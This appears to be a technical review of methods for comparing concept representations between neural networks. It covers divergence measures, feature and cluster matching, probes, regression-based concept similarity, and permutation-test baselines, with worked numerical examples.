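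Ponde and colleagues also measured how far images of a concept were from their own blueprint. Two of the concepts, microscopy images and rangoli (South Asian decorative art with geometric and floral patterns), are not among the classifiers' labels. Both had much higher KL than cats, dogs or cars. The labels the classifiers gave them were also more scattered, with the five most common covering only 37–63% of the images, compared with 89–99% for the familiar concepts. This fits the idea that the networks have no single stable pattern for an unfamiliar concept. However, rangoli may simply look more varied than cats, and the score can't distinguish these explanations.

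The next tests compared variations within a single concept. KL from a blueprint of Indian roads was consistently higher for photographs of Turkish roads than for other photographs of Indian roads. The road photographs came from different public collections, so differences between cameras may explain part of this gap. Sleeping and standing cats had nearly the same KL from a blueprint of sleeping cats.

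Activations in language models are often negative, so they can't be read as shares of a total. For GPT-OSS-20B and BERT-large, Ponde and colleagues instead made two histograms for each neuron, one for each kind of sentence. They ran 100 sentences of each kind through each model, averaged the last layer's activations over each sentence, and sorted each neuron's values into 50 bins with the same edges for both kinds. They then computed KL between the two histograms and averaged it over neurons. The outcomes in these distributions are ranges of activation, and a low score means that individual neurons take similar values for both kinds of sentence.

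The sentences covered six categories: computer science, Shakespeare, information security, the theory of computation, and tweets about the 2020 US election with and without hate speech. In both models, the two kinds of tweet had the lowest KL divergence of any pair. Six categories make 15 pairs, so agreement on the closest pair is less likely to be chance than agreement on the order of three pairs.

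Other measures also showed little separation. The distance between the two kinds of tweet was only 1.012 times the average distance within a kind, compared with at least 1.358 for the academic pairs. The covariances of the two kinds differed significantly in GPT-OSS-20B (p = 0.025) but not in BERT (p = 0.130). Adding a prompt that asked for a hate-speech classification did not help.

Ponde and colleagues suggest that the representations become less distinct as concepts become more ambiguous to people. But the tweets might be closer simply because they all came from one collection about one event, while the academic categories differ in subject and vocabulary. The ratios also don't fall steadily as the categories become more alike. In BERT, the two branches of computer science were slightly better separated (1.505) than computer science and Shakespeare (1.487).

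A network may be able to distinguish two concepts even when their histogram KL is low. Suppose two neurons have activations (1, 1) or (−1, −1) equally often for one concept, and (1, −1) or (−1, 1) equally often for the other. Each neuron has the same histogram for both concepts, so KL is zero, but the product of the two activations is always 1 for the first concept and −1 for the second. Ponde and colleagues caution that poor separation does not rule out classification, and they call their findings indicative because they tested only four models with 100 examples per category.

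Comparing distributions over the units of two different models requires some measure of how alike the units are. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, worked this out for two sparse autoencoders trained on the same layer. They weight each feature by its share of the dictionary's total energy, where a feature's energy is its average squared activation. The two dictionaries have no features in common, so instead of KL they use optimal transport, the method behind the Wasserstein distance. Moving weight from feature $j$ to feature $k$ costs

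$$c_{jk}=2\left(1-\frac{\mathbb E[h_jh_k]}{\sqrt{\mathbb E[h_j^2]\,\mathbb E[h_k^2]}}\right),$$

where $h_j$ and $h_k$ are the features' activations on the same inputs. The cost is 0 if the two activations are always proportional and 2 if the features are never active together. This formula needs only common inputs, so it would also work between networks.

A low total cost means that features with similar activation patterns carry similar shares of the energy. But the cost can be high even when no concept is missing. If one dictionary has a "cat" feature and the other splits it into equally active features for tabby and black cats, the cost of moving the weight is 0.59, even though the two features together match the first exactly. Rare features have little energy, so losing one hardly changes the total cost.

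The cost also depends on how we define similarity. Suvorikova and colleagues prove that two features can have the same direction in activation space and never be active together, or have perpendicular directions and always be active together.

### Distributions over concept values

Outcomes can also be the answers to a question such as "Is this a cat, a dog, a car or a truck?" A researcher can train a probe, a small classifier that takes a layer's activations and returns a probability for each answer. With one probe per network, the disagreement over $m$ inputs is

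$$\frac1m\sum_{x}\sum_{c}p_A(c\mid x)\log\frac{p_A(c\mid x)}{p_B(c\mid x)},$$

where $p_A(c\mid x)$ is the probability that network A's probe gives to concept $c$ for input $x$. The same formula works without probes if we use the class probabilities that the networks themselves output. Klabunde and colleagues report that researchers often use KL to train one network to imitate another, but commonly choose JS when they only want to measure similarity.

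Soft clustering also gives each input a set of probabilities, one for each cluster. But the cluster numbers are arbitrary, so cluster 1 in one network may correspond to cluster 3 in the other, and the clusters have to be matched before the probabilities can be compared. One way is to choose the relabelling that minimizes the summed KL divergence, a criterion that *label.switching* (2015), a paper on a statistical software package, attributes to Matthew Stephens.

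A low average KL means that the two networks assign similar probabilities to each input, which is called instance-wise alignment. Comparing only their average probabilities measures distributional alignment, which is much weaker. Suppose network A gives "cat" and "dog" probabilities of (0.9, 0.1) for one photograph and (0.1, 0.9) for another, while network B does the reverse. Both networks' probabilities average to (0.5, 0.5), so the KL between the averages is zero. But the networks disagree about both photographs, so the average of the two per-photograph KLs is 1.76.

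A high KL divergence may reflect a difference in confidence instead of content. If A's probe gives "cat" a probability of 0.9 and B's gives it 0.999, both favor the same answer, but the KL divergence is 0.37. Most of this comes from "not a cat", to which A's probe assigns 0.1 and B's assigns a hundredth of that.

A low value can also be misleading, because a powerful probe may learn the concept from its training labels instead of finding it in the representation. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes a check that Hewitt and Liang introduced in 2019. They train the same kind of probe on randomly assigned labels and subtract its accuracy from the accuracy on the real labels. If a probe gets 95% on real labels and 90% on random ones, it can fit even arbitrary labels, so its high accuracy is weak evidence that the representation encodes the concept.

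Even reliable probes may agree only because they learned the same labels. Two probes that are each right 99% of the time must agree at least 98% of the time, however differently the networks represent the inputs.

Networks trained to output the same labels have the same problem. Singh and Pakrashi (2026), in *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?*, compared eight image classifiers with people who had labelled the same images. For each image, they measured the classifiers' disagreement as the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the predictions, which is a version of JS divergence for more than two distributions. They also checked whether all eight classifiers chose the same label. On photographs of facial expressions, the classifiers were unanimous for 56.3% of images, while people were unanimous for 28.0%. For a third of all images, the classifiers were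 unanimous but people were divided.

On photographs of animals and vehicles, the gap was larger, at 83.5% for the networks against 35.7% for people. But that comparison is unfair to people, because about 50 of them labelled each image and a single dissenting vote broke unanimity. The images of expressions had at most ten votes each, so the first comparison is more reliable. Singh and Pakrashi point out that the classifiers had trained on one label per image, which contained no information about ambiguity. Agreement between such networks may therefore result from the labels, and it is weak evidence that they share a concept of, say, contempt.

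### Distributions over map cells

d'Aquin (2023), in *Finding Concept Representations in Neural Networks with Self-Organizing Maps*, divided activation space into regions and counted where a concept's examples fell. A self-organizing map is a grid of cells, each with its own point in activation space. During training, each input goes to the cell with the most similar point, and that cell and its neighbours on the grid move a little towards the input. Nearby cells therefore come to hold similar inputs.

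d'Aquin trained a map of 15 × 15 cells on a layer's activations for a whole dataset. Let $Q$ be the share of all inputs in each of the 225 cells and $P$ the share of one concept's examples. The score is $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)$, also called relative entropy. Zero means that the concept's examples are spread over the map like everything else. If they all fall in cells that hold a tenth of the data, in the same proportions as the rest of the data there, the score is ln 10, or about 2.3.

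One test used a network that predicts from a painter's biography whether a major museum shows the painter's work. d'Aquin assumed that "in a museum" and "not in a museum" should become more distinct from layer to layer, since the network must eventually separate them. Relative entropy rose across the layers for both classes, with values from 0.039 to 0.52. The three alternative measures, based on the entropy of the concept's map alone, the best single cell and cosine distance, changed across the layers very differently for the two classes. Painters from Florence were among the high-scoring categories in the last layer, which may mean that the network's predictions depend on the city.

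The score depends on how many examples a concept has. A concept's examples are part of the dataset, so if they make up a share $f$ of it, the score can't exceed $\ln(1/f)$. This limit is 0.69 for a concept that covers half the data and 4.6 for one that covers a hundredth. Small concepts also score high by chance. If the data were spread evenly over the 225 cells, any 20 painters would score at least $\ln(225/20)$, or 2.42, because they can occupy at most 20 cells. The collection's 151 French painters would score at least 0.40, which is within the range of the two museum classes. D'Aquin ranked artistic movements with little more than 20 painters, so some of the differences between movements may come from their size.

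The same concern applies to a second test, which used a network that estimates people's ages from photographs. Ethnicities had higher scores on average than genders. D'Aquin took this to suggest that ethnicity mattered more to the network, while noting that bias in the data might also explain it. But there were more ethnic groups than genders, so the ethnic groups were smaller on average.

Small samples can distort the Jensen-Shannon (JS) divergence. *Generative Energy-Based Modeling of Binary Data with Hypernetworks* (2026) notes that when there are many bins, two small samples from the same source may have no occupied bins in common, and JS then takes its maximum value of ln 2. Comparing all concepts at the same sample size partly remedies this. *A Note on the Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Discretized Empirical Distributions* (2026) did this for collections of scientific preprints by repeatedly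 drawing subsamples the size of the smallest collection.

Each network needs its own map, so the cells in one map don't correspond to the cells in another. Researchers can compare the scores, for example to see whether "Florentine" stands out in both networks, but it could stand out from other painters for different reasons in each.

### Whole similarity structures

The last approach starts from a table of similarities between inputs, like the one behind CKA. Suppose the table $S$ has 1 on its diagonal and no negative eigenvalues. If we divide it by the number of inputs, its eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ sum to 1, so we can treat them as probabilities. Physicists call such a matrix a density matrix and use it to describe a mixture of quantum states. Its von Neumann entropy is the ordinary entropy of its eigenvalues,

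$$K(S)=-\sum_i\lambda_i\log_2\lambda_i.$$

The quantum JS divergence between two networks' tables is then

$$K\!\left(\tfrac12(S_A+S_B)\right)-\tfrac12\big(K(S_A)+K(S_B)\big).$$

*The Representation Jensen-Shannon Divergence* (2023) notes that the divergence is symmetric, bounded, always defined, and positive whenever the two matrices differ. Its maximum is 1 bit.

Suppose network A's table gives a similarity of 1 to two animals or two vehicles and 0 to an animal and a vehicle. Network D's table instead groups the small things, cat and car, and the large things, dog and truck. After normalization, each table has two nonzero eigenvalues of ½, so each has an entropy of 1 bit. The average of the two tables has eigenvalues of ½, ¼, ¼ and 0 and an entropy of 1.5 bits, so the divergence is 0.5 bits. The divergence reflects the different groupings, which comparing the entropies alone would miss,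 because the rows refer to the same photographs in both tables.

Szymanski, McCane and Atkinson (2021), in *Conceptual capacity and effective complexity of neural networks*, used this formula to define "conceptual divergence". Their concepts are the classification rules given by the network's best linear approximation at each input, rather than clusters or features. The similarity between two inputs is the share of all sampled inputs that their two rules label the same way. Entropy is low when the network uses nearly the same rule everywhere and rises as it uses more distinct rules.

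Szymanski and colleagues compared three networks trained on the same small photographs: a small network with two convolutional layers, VGG16, and ResNet101. The small network and VGG16 were much closer to each other than to ResNet101, although VGG16 has 14 times as many weights. They suggested that this was because ResNet101 has skip connections, which carry activations past some layers, and the other two don't. However, when they compared four VGG16s with four ResNet101s, the ResNet101s were mostly as far from each other as from the VGG16s. A comparison with only one ResNet101 therefore can't show that the architecture caused the difference.

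This similarity table depends only on the function that the network computes, so two networks that give the same outputs for every input have a conceptual divergence of zero, however different their hidden layers are. Networks with different outputs can also have a divergence of zero, because the table records whether a network's rules agree with each other but not what the rules are. For example, a linear network has the same linear approximation at every input, so its table contains only 1s. Any two linear networks therefore have a conceptual divergence of zero, even if one labels every cat correctly and the other labels every cat as a truck. A table of similarities between hidden activations would depend on the representation instead, and the same divergence formula would apply to it.

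Szymanski and colleagues also describe the method as slow and fairly crude. It requires computing the eigenvalues of a table with one row per input, which meant 6,000 rows in the comparison of three networks, and it returns one number for all concepts together.

The table compares the five constructions in the forms described here.

| Outcomes | What the two sides must share | What leaves the score unchanged | Question it answers |
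|---|---|---|---|
| Shared inputs | The same inputs | Adding a constant to a neuron's responses; reordering neurons | Does any neuron in the other network respond most to the same inputs? |
| Neurons | The same neurons, so one network only, unless a cost links the units | Reordering neurons; scaling all activations together | Does this concept activate the layer in the same proportions as that one? |
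| Concept values | The same inputs and matched concept labels | With unrestricted linear probes, any invertible linear map of a layer | Can we read the same answers from both networks? |
| Map cells | The same map, so one layer of one network only | Rotating or uniformly scaling the layer, apart from chance in training the map | Do the concept's examples occupy an unusual part of activation space? |
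| None: a similarity table instead | The same inputs in the same order | For conceptual divergence, any change that preserves the network's function | Do both networks relate the inputs to each other in the same way? |

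## How are unlabelled clusters and features matched between networks?

Suppose networks A and B each sort 100 photographs into the same two clusters, 50 animals and 50 vehicles, but the animals are cluster 1 in A and cluster 2 in B. The networks agree perfectly, but if a cat's membership probabilities are (0.99, 0.01) in A and (0.01, 0.99) in B, the KL divergence between them is 4.50. The average over all 100 photographs is also 4.50 if every photograph has equally confident memberships, and it is infinite if memberships are all-or-nothing. Swapping B's two cluster numbers reduces every KL divergence to zero.

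Features have the same problem. Entry 17 in one SAE's dictionary has no special connection to entry 17 in another's. Researchers can avoid this by training a common dictionary on both networks. Otherwise, they need either a score that ignores the numbering or a rule for matching entries.

### Scores that ignore the numbering

Scores for clusterings usually start from a co-occurrence table, which counts how many inputs fall in each combination of clusters. Suppose the two networks agree less well than before:

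| | B's cluster 1 | B's cluster 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's cluster 1 | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| A's cluster 2 | 10 | 40 | 50 |

Renumbering the clusters only reorders the rows or columns, so any score that treats all cells alike stays the same.

Mutual information measures how much a photograph's cluster in one network tells us about its cluster in the other. Let $p_{ij}$ be the share of photographs in A's cluster $i$ and B's cluster $j$, and let $p_i$ and $q_j$ be the overall shares of those clusters. Then

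$$I(A;B)=\sum_{i,j}p_{ij}\ln\frac{p_{ij}}{p_i q_j}.$$

This is the KL divergence from the actual table to the table expected if the clusterings were unrelated, which here has 25 photographs in every cell. The two cells of 40 contribute 2 × 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.25) = 0.376, and the two cells of 10 contribute −0.183, for a total of 0.193 nats. Perfect agreement would give ln 2, or 0.693. Unlike the KL divergences between two networks' distributions, this one is large when the networks agree.

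The variation of information measures what remains unknown. It adds the uncertainty about A's cluster once we know B's to the uncertainty about B's cluster once we know A's:

$$\mathrm{VI}=H(A\mid B)+H(B\mid A)=H(A)+H(B)-2I(A;B),$$

where $H$ is entropy. In the example, it is 0.693 + 0.693 − 2 × 0.193 = 1.00 nat. Each of the two terms is 0.50, so knowing a photograph's cluster in B only reduces the uncertainty about its cluster in A from 0.69 nats to 0.50. The variation of information is zero only when the clusterings are identical apart from their numbering, and it obeys the triangle inequality. Vinh, Epps and Bailey (2010), in *Information Theoretic Measures for Clusterings Comparison*, study a whole family of related measures, including normalized and chance-corrected versions.

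The Rand index instead measures the fraction of pairs of photographs on which two clusterings agree. They agree on a pair if both put the two photographs together or both separate them. A hundred photographs make 4,950 pairs. Both networks keep 1,650 of these together, because the two cells of 40 contain 780 pairs each and the two cells of 10 contain 45 each. Both separate another 1,700. The index is therefore 3,350/4,950, or 0.68.

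Much of this agreement would arise by chance. If we shuffle the photographs between clusters while keeping the cluster sizes fixed, the two clusterings still agree on half the pairs on average. The adjusted Rand index subtracts this expected value $E$ and rescales the result so that perfect agreement still scores 1:

$$\mathrm{ARI}=\frac{R-E}{1-E}=\frac{0.677-0.500}{1-0.500}=0.35.$$

The two indices differ because the adjusted index counts only agreement above chance. Here the chance level is 0.50, so a Rand index of 0.68 is 0.18 above chance, out of a possible 0.50. Chance agreement is higher with more clusters, because most pairs are then in different clusters in both networks. Two unrelated clusterings of 100 photographs into ten groups of ten have an average Rand index of 0.83, but an average adjusted index of zero.

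The scores also respond differently when one network divides the inputs more finely. In the third row below, B has split each of A's clusters into two equal parts.

| Co-occurrence table | Mutual information | Variation of information | Rand | Adjusted Rand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same clusters, numbers swapped: (0, 50), (50, 0) | 0.69 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Partial agreement: (40, 10), (10, 40) | 0.19 | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.35 |
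| B splits A's clusters: (25, 25, 0, 0), (0, 0, 25, 25) | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.49 |
| Unrelated: (25, 25), (25, 25) | 0 | 1.39 | 0.49 | −0.01 |

Mutual information is as high for the split as for perfect agreement, because B's cluster still determines A's. The variation of information rises to 0.69 because A's cluster doesn't determine B's. Reporting its two terms separately would show the direction of the split, since the uncertainty is zero for A given B and 0.69 for B given A.

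Graded membership is harder to handle. If we fill in the table by multiplying the two networks' membership probabilities for each photograph and adding up the products, we treat their uncertainty about each photograph as independent. This can make the mutual information low even when the memberships are identical. For example, if both networks give every animal (0.9, 0.1) and every vehicle (0.1, 0.9), the table is (41, 9), (9, 41), and the mutual information is only 0.22.

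A generalized Rand index avoids this by comparing how each network relates pairs of inputs. For memberships $u_i$ that sum to 1, one version gives each pair a similarity of

$$e(x,y)=1-\tfrac12\sum_i|u_i(x)-u_i(y)|$$

and subtracts from 1 the average absolute difference between $e_A$ and $e_B$ over all pairs. In the example, both networks give two animals a similarity of 1 and an animal and a vehicle a similarity of 0.2, so the index is 1. With all-or-nothing membership, it equals the ordinary Rand index.

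### Rules for pairing features

A feature has a level of activation on every input, so researchers usually start by computing the similarity between each feature of A and each feature of B over the probe set. Correlation is the most common measure because it doesn't depend on the scale of either feature. Mutual information also detects nonlinear relationships. If one feature measures how bright an image is and another responds to both very bright and very dark images, their correlation may be zero even though brightness determines both. But mutual information requires more data to estimate, and a high value doesn't mean that two features respond to the same inputs, because a feature that is active exactly when another is inactive also has high mutual information with it.

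The simplest way to pair features is to match each feature of A to its most similar feature in B. Suppose A has features for cats, cat faces and whiskers, and B has features for cats, trucks and roads. A's features correlate with B's "cat" at 0.90, 0.85 and 0.80, and with B's other two features at zero. The average best match is 0.85, which overstates the agreement because all three features are matched to B's "cat". Matching from B to A gives 0.90, 0 and 0, with an average of 0.30. Researchers who use best matches should therefore match in both directions and count how many different features are used as matches.

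One-to-one assignment prevents this by letting each feature be used only once. In the example, the best assignment also has an average correlation of 0.30. Repeatedly matching the strongest remaining pair can give a poor result overall. Suppose the correlations of A's first feature with B's two features are 0.9 and 0.8, and those of A's second feature are 0.8 and 0.1. Taking the 0.9 first leaves only the 0.1, for a total of 1.0, while the other assignment gives 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6. The Hungarian algorithm always finds the assignment with the highest total. Its number of steps grows roughly with the cube of the number of features, so it can handle layers that are too large to try every assignment.

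One-to-one assignment cannot represent a split. If network B splits network A's "cat" feature into tabby and black cats, the assignment pairs "cat" with one of them and either leaves the other unmatched or pairs it with something unrelated. Optimal transport can represent the split because it lets a feature divide its weight among several partners. Suppose "cat" and "vehicle" each have a weight of 1/2 in A, while in B the tabby and black-cat features have 1/4 each and "vehicle" has 1/2. The optimal plan sends half of the weight of "cat" to each of the two cat features and all the weight of "vehicle" to "vehicle". If B instead merges two of A's features, the plan sends the weight of both to the merged feature.

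The result depends on the weights. If B's three features have equal weight, its two cat features must receive 2/3 in total, but A's "cat" can supply only 1/2. The remaining 1/6 must come from "vehicle", so the plan links vehicles to cats, although neither network does. Transport must also match all the weight, even when a feature has no counterpart, unless the researcher uses a variant that allows unmatched weight with a penalty.

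Regression can match a combination of features in one network, such as the sum of two features for different kinds of cat, to a single feature in another. It can therefore find shared information that one-to-one pairing misses, but it does not show that the networks divide that information into the same concepts.

### Matching neurons in trained networks

*Convergent Learning* (Li, Yosinski and colleagues, 2015) was an early attempt to pair the neurons of deep networks. The researchers trained four image classifiers with the same architecture from different random starting weights, reaching accuracies between 58.65% and 58.84%. They correlated each neuron's activations with those of every neuron in the same layer of another network. They then compared each neuron's best match with its partner in the best one-to-one assignment.

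The two methods mostly chose the same partners for neurons with high correlations. Where they differed, the one-to-one partner was often a much worse match. Li and colleagues suggested that networks may use different numbers of neurons for the same content. If one network has six neurons for faces and the other has five, one-to-one assignment must pair the sixth with an almost unrelated neuron. But some neurons had no close partner even when partners could be reused. In the first layer, the correlations of the best matches ranged from about 0.3 to nearly 1.

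The share of neurons with no match above 0.5 varied greatly between layers:

| Layer | Neurons with no match above 0.5 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 17% |
| 2 | 37% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 4 | 92% |
| 5 | 75% |

These networks were equally accurate, even though most neurons in their third to fifth layers had no individual counterpart. The matches changed little when Li and colleagues replaced correlation with mutual information, estimated from 60,000 activation samples. In the first layer, seven of the eight best-matched pairs stayed the same. The choice of similarity measure therefore doesn't seem to explain the missing matches.

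They next tried to predict each neuron from a weighted sum of neurons in the other network, with a penalty that pushed most of the weights to zero. In the first layer, which has 96 neurons, each prediction used 4.7 neurons on average and had an error of 0.235, compared with 0.170 with no penalty and 0.517 with the strongest penalty. In the second layer, predictions that used 2.5 neurons on average were almost as good as those made with no penalty. Many neurons with no one-to-one match therefore had a small group of neurons in the other network that carried the same information.

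Li and colleagues grouped first-layer neurons from both networks by the size of these prediction weights. Most of the smallest groups contained one neuron from each network. Some larger groups contained four from each, and the two sets of four seemed to cover the same kinds of pattern. Li and colleagues concluded that networks learn common low-dimensional subspaces but use different individual neurons to span them. Networks A and B in the four-photograph example differ in the same way.

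The evidence for this is limited to early layers. In the third to fifth layers, prediction was poor even with no penalty, and Li and colleagues didn't know why. The representations might differ, or the training of the map might have failed. There is some evidence of failed training in the fourth layer, where the error was 0.478 with no penalty but 0.423 with a mild one, so the map without a penalty was not the best linear map.

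### Concepts as curved surfaces

Neurons and SAE features are both directions in activation space, but a concept's examples may not lie along a direction. For example, if a camera circles a cat, the representations of its photographs might form a ring. No direction can separate the ring from points inside it, because along any direction those points fall between two parts of the ring. A method that looks only for directions might therefore divide the ring into several concepts or miss it.

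*Beyond Scalars* (Vielhaben, Bareeva and colleagues, 2025) defines concepts as manifolds, which are surfaces that may be curved or have fewer dimensions than the space around them. It describes each input by proximity scores, which measure how close the input's representation is to each concept's manifold, so an input can belong to several concepts to different degrees.

They then compare the two networks' proximity scores with a generalized Rand index, which doesn't require matching the concepts first. They also divide the index into contributions from pairs of concepts, one from each network. For all-or-nothing clusters, the cells of the co-occurrence table give a similar breakdown. In the example, both networks kept 1,650 pairs of photographs together. Of these, 780 came from the cell for A's cluster 1 and B's cluster 1, and only 45 from the cell for A's cluster 1 and B's cluster 2. The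 larger contribution suggests that A's cluster 1 corresponds to B's cluster 1. The breakdown can also show that a moderate overall score comes from a few concepts that match well and others that hardly match at all.

In a sanity check by Vielhaben and colleagues, the manifold definition worked better than linear baselines for comparing networks. This supports using curved concepts for such comparisons, but it doesn't establish that any particular concept is curved, since a more flexible definition can also fit groups that happen to lie close together. Their Rand index isn't adjusted for chance either, so high values should be read as cautiously as the 0.83 for unrelated clusterings.

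They applied the method to four vision transformers, which are image networks that divide an image into patches and process them together. The networks' training ranged from full supervision with human labels to self-supervision, in which the training signal comes from the images themselves. They found that some concepts were common to all four networks and that more supervision tended to go with less semantic organization in the representations.

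One possible explanation is that ordinary training on labels doesn't directly reward placing related classes near each other. A classifier is penalised as much for mistaking a tabby cat for a lynx as for mistaking it for a truck, so it can do well without keeping the two cat classes close together. But four networks are too few to isolate the effect of supervision, especially since networks trained by different methods may also differ in their training data.

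A network whose concepts are less organized by meaning may still have features that are easy to recognize individually. In *Can Human Perceptual Similarity Alignment Improve Interpretability in Visual Representations?*, Colin, Oliver and Serre (2026) showed people a visualization of an SAE feature and maps of the image regions that mattered to it, then tested whether they could predict where it would activate in a new image. Features from self-supervised vision transformers were consistently less interpretable than those from supervised ones. A researcher who matches features by looking at them may therefore find the work easier in supervised networks, whether or not those networks share more concepts.

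### Predicting one network's concepts from another's activations

Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona developed a method that combines concept extraction with regression. In *Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts*, they define a visual concept as a group of images that produce similar activation patterns. For each class, such as "barbell", they collected images that a network assigned to that class and cut each one into 16 patches, so that a patch would be more likely to show a single thing. They enlarged the patches, ran them through the network, and factorized the table of activations $\mathbf A_1$ into two smaller tables:

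$$\mathbf A_1\approx \mathbf U_1\mathbf W_1.$$

Each of the ten rows of $\mathbf W_1$ is a concept's direction in activation space, and $\mathbf U_1$ records how strongly each concept is present in each patch. The same procedure was applied to the second network, and the two sets of patches were then combined so that both networks' concepts had values on the same inputs.

A regression then predicts each column of $\mathbf U_1$ from the second network's activations, with a penalty that favours using few neurons. A concept's similarity score is the correlation between its predicted and actual values on new images.

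The regression uses the second network's full activations because its extracted concepts may be divided differently. One network might have a single concept for a dog's ears and snout, while the other has a concept for each. The best match between concepts would then have a lower correlation, even though the networks contain the same information. In the experiments, the best match usually scored lower than the regression, so the paper treats the best match's score as a noisy lower bound.

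The method passed a test with a known answer. Kondapaneni and colleagues trained two small classifiers on photographs of birds. They added a pink square to 70% of the first network's photographs of common eiders, a kind of duck, so the square helped to identify the species. They added it to half of the second network's photographs of every species, so it did not help there. Both networks were about 34% accurate. The first network developed a concept for the square, and the similarity score for predicting that concept from the second network was close to zero. Two of the first network's other eider concepts, for the bird's black and white pattern and for a water background, still had high scores.

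In four comparisons between larger networks, most concepts scored above 0.6. Two vision transformers, pretrained with different self-supervised methods (DINO and MAE) and then trained further on bird photographs, had an average similarity of 0.80. Two DINO networks whose further training used different random seeds averaged 0.89, but they shared their pretraining, so this score doesn't measure agreement between networks trained separately from the start.

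Some concepts had low scores despite being important to a network's decisions. To measure importance, the researchers gradually increased the concept values from zero to their actual level and averaged the effect of each on the class score. In one case, a ResNet-50 had a concept for hands lifting a barbell, which the regression from a small vision transformer overestimated on images of weight plates and underestimated on images of people near gym equipment. The transformer seemed to represent the equipment without a separate concept for lifting it.

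This comparison uses the images with the largest prediction errors because the images that activate a concept most can be misleading. Two concepts may have the same top ten images but be uncorrelated over all the others. The regression makes this more likely, since minimizing squared error favours predicting the largest values accurately. Two SAE features with the same name and similar top images may therefore disagree on most inputs.

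### Do poorly predicted concepts affect decisions?

A low similarity score might not matter if the errors fall on images where the concept has no influence. To test this, Kondapaneni and colleagues replaced one concept's column in the first network's concept values with values predicted from the second network, rebuilt the activations by multiplying by $\mathbf W_1$, and passed them to the first network's classifier. As a baseline, they did the same with values predicted from the first network's own activations. They measured the KL divergence between the two sets of class outputs and how often the predicted labels agreed. KL is well defined here because both outputs come from the same classifier and refer to the same classes.

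As the similarity score fell for important concepts, the KL increased and the labels agreed less often. Even poor predictions of unimportant concepts had no effect on the KL. The outputs of two networks can therefore differ only slightly even when the second network lacks one of the first network's concepts. A regression from a ResNet-50's activations could not reproduce a small vision transformer's concept for mixed fruit including strawberries, which was one of the least similar concepts that affected the output.

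Kondapaneni and colleagues concluded that many concepts of medium similarity and medium importance account for most of the differences between networks, while a few important concepts are nearly unique to one network. The test supports the claim that these concepts matter to the first network, but it provides less evidence about why two networks disagree on a particular photograph, because the second network may reach the same label using other concepts. The researchers note that there are many correct ways to classify an image, so lacking a concept does not necessarily make a network less accurate.

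Networks can also differ in accuracy without a large increase in dissimilar concepts. Kondapaneni and colleagues trained a network on bird photographs without 169 classes of water birds, then retrained only its final classifier on all the birds. Its accuracy was 25%, compared with 34% for a network trained on all the birds from the start. Yet the two had only slightly more dissimilar concepts than two networks that differed only in their random seed. When they instead added photographs of cars to one network's training, both networks had many more dissimilar concepts. The network trained on cars had concepts for particular models, such as a racing stripe associated with one sports car, while the other had car-related concepts that depended mainly on colour.

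The number of poorly matched concepts also depends on how many concepts researchers extract. When Kondapaneni and colleagues extracted more than ten per class, the factorization reproduced the activations more accurately, but the number of dissimilar concepts rose disproportionately. Reports of the percentage of concepts that two networks share, or of SAE features that match, therefore need to state the dictionary size.

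## When does an agreement score reflect chance or method?

Two tables of independent random numbers, each with 1,024 rows (inputs) and 1,024 columns (neurons), have a linear CKA of about 0.5. Two layers of that size can therefore score 0.5 without any real correspondence between them. A measure's null baseline is the score it gives when there is no real correspondence. Baselines differ between measures and can change with the number of inputs or the width of the layers, so we can't interpret a raw score without knowing its baseline.

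### Permutation tests

The usual way to find the baseline is to break the correspondence between the two networks' inputs on purpose:

1. Compute the score with the rows of the two activation tables correctly paired.
2. Put the rows of one table in a random order, so that A's response to a cat may be paired with B's response to a truck, and compute the score again.
3. Repeat the second step a few hundred times. The results form the null distribution.
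4. Count the shuffles that score at least as high as the correct pairing. The p-value is this count plus one, divided by the number of shuffles plus one.

Because low divergence means agreement, we count the shuffled pairings that score at least as low as the original pairing. Shuffling leaves each network's own clusters and distances unchanged, so any change in the score comes from the pairing.

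Four photographs have only 24 possible orders, so we can compute CKA for all of them. Network A and its rotated copy B have a CKA of 1 when the photographs are correctly paired. Over the 24 orders, CKA is 1, 0.94, 0.47 and 0.06 four times each and 0.24 eight times, with an average of 0.49. Four of the 24 orders score 1, so the p-value is 4/24, or 0.17, and even perfect agreement on four photographs could easily be chance.

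Network D, which stretches A's size feature, had a CKA of 0.39 with A. This is below the average of 0.46 over all orders, so it is no evidence of agreement. But D still carries both of A's features, so a score at chance level doesn't show that two networks have nothing in common.

For larger probe sets, Gröger and colleagues recommend at least 200 shuffles. The smallest possible p-value is then 1/201, or about 0.005.

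The test assumes that the inputs are interchangeable if there is no real correspondence. This fails if, for example, the probe set contains ten similar frames from each of 100 videos. These frames provide much less independent evidence than 1,000 unrelated images would, so shuffling them individually can make the p-value too small. Shuffling whole videos avoids this. *The Platonic Brain* (2026), which compares models of electrical brain recordings, handles a similar problem by shifting one sequence of recordings relative to the other and wrapping the end around to the start. This preserves the order in time and lets the researchers try every possible shift.

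To test whether the divergence between two histograms reflects chance, we can pool the two samples, split the pool at random into two samples of the original sizes, and recompute the divergence. Shuffling the pairs wouldn't change the divergence, because a histogram doesn't depend on the order of its values.

### The sampling floor of histogram KL

KL divergence also has a baseline above zero. Suppose we draw two samples of sizes $n$ and $m$ from the same distribution and sort them into $k$ bins. The true divergence is zero, but the two histograms will differ by chance. Let $p_i$ be the true probability of bin $i$, and let $\hat p_i$ and $\hat q_i$ be its shares of the two samples. If both shares are close to $p_i$, expanding the logarithm gives

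$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\hat P\,\|\,\hat Q)\approx\frac12\sum_i\frac{(\hat p_i-\hat q_i)^2}{p_i}.$$

The variance of $\hat p_i$ is $p_i(1-p_i)/n$ and that of $\hat q_i$ is $p_i(1-p_i)/m$. The samples are independent, so the expected squared difference is the sum of the two variances. Therefore

$$\mathbb E\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\approx\frac12\left(\frac1n+\frac1m\right)\sum_i(1-p_i)=\frac{(k-1)(n+m)}{2nm}.$$

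With 50 bins and 100 values in each sample, as in the language-model histograms of Ponde and colleagues, two samples from the same distribution would appear to disagree by 49 × 200/20,000, or 0.49 nats. The "cat" feature and its near match differed by only 0.027 nats. Reducing this apparent disagreement below 0.01 nats with 50 bins would require about 4,900 values in each sample.

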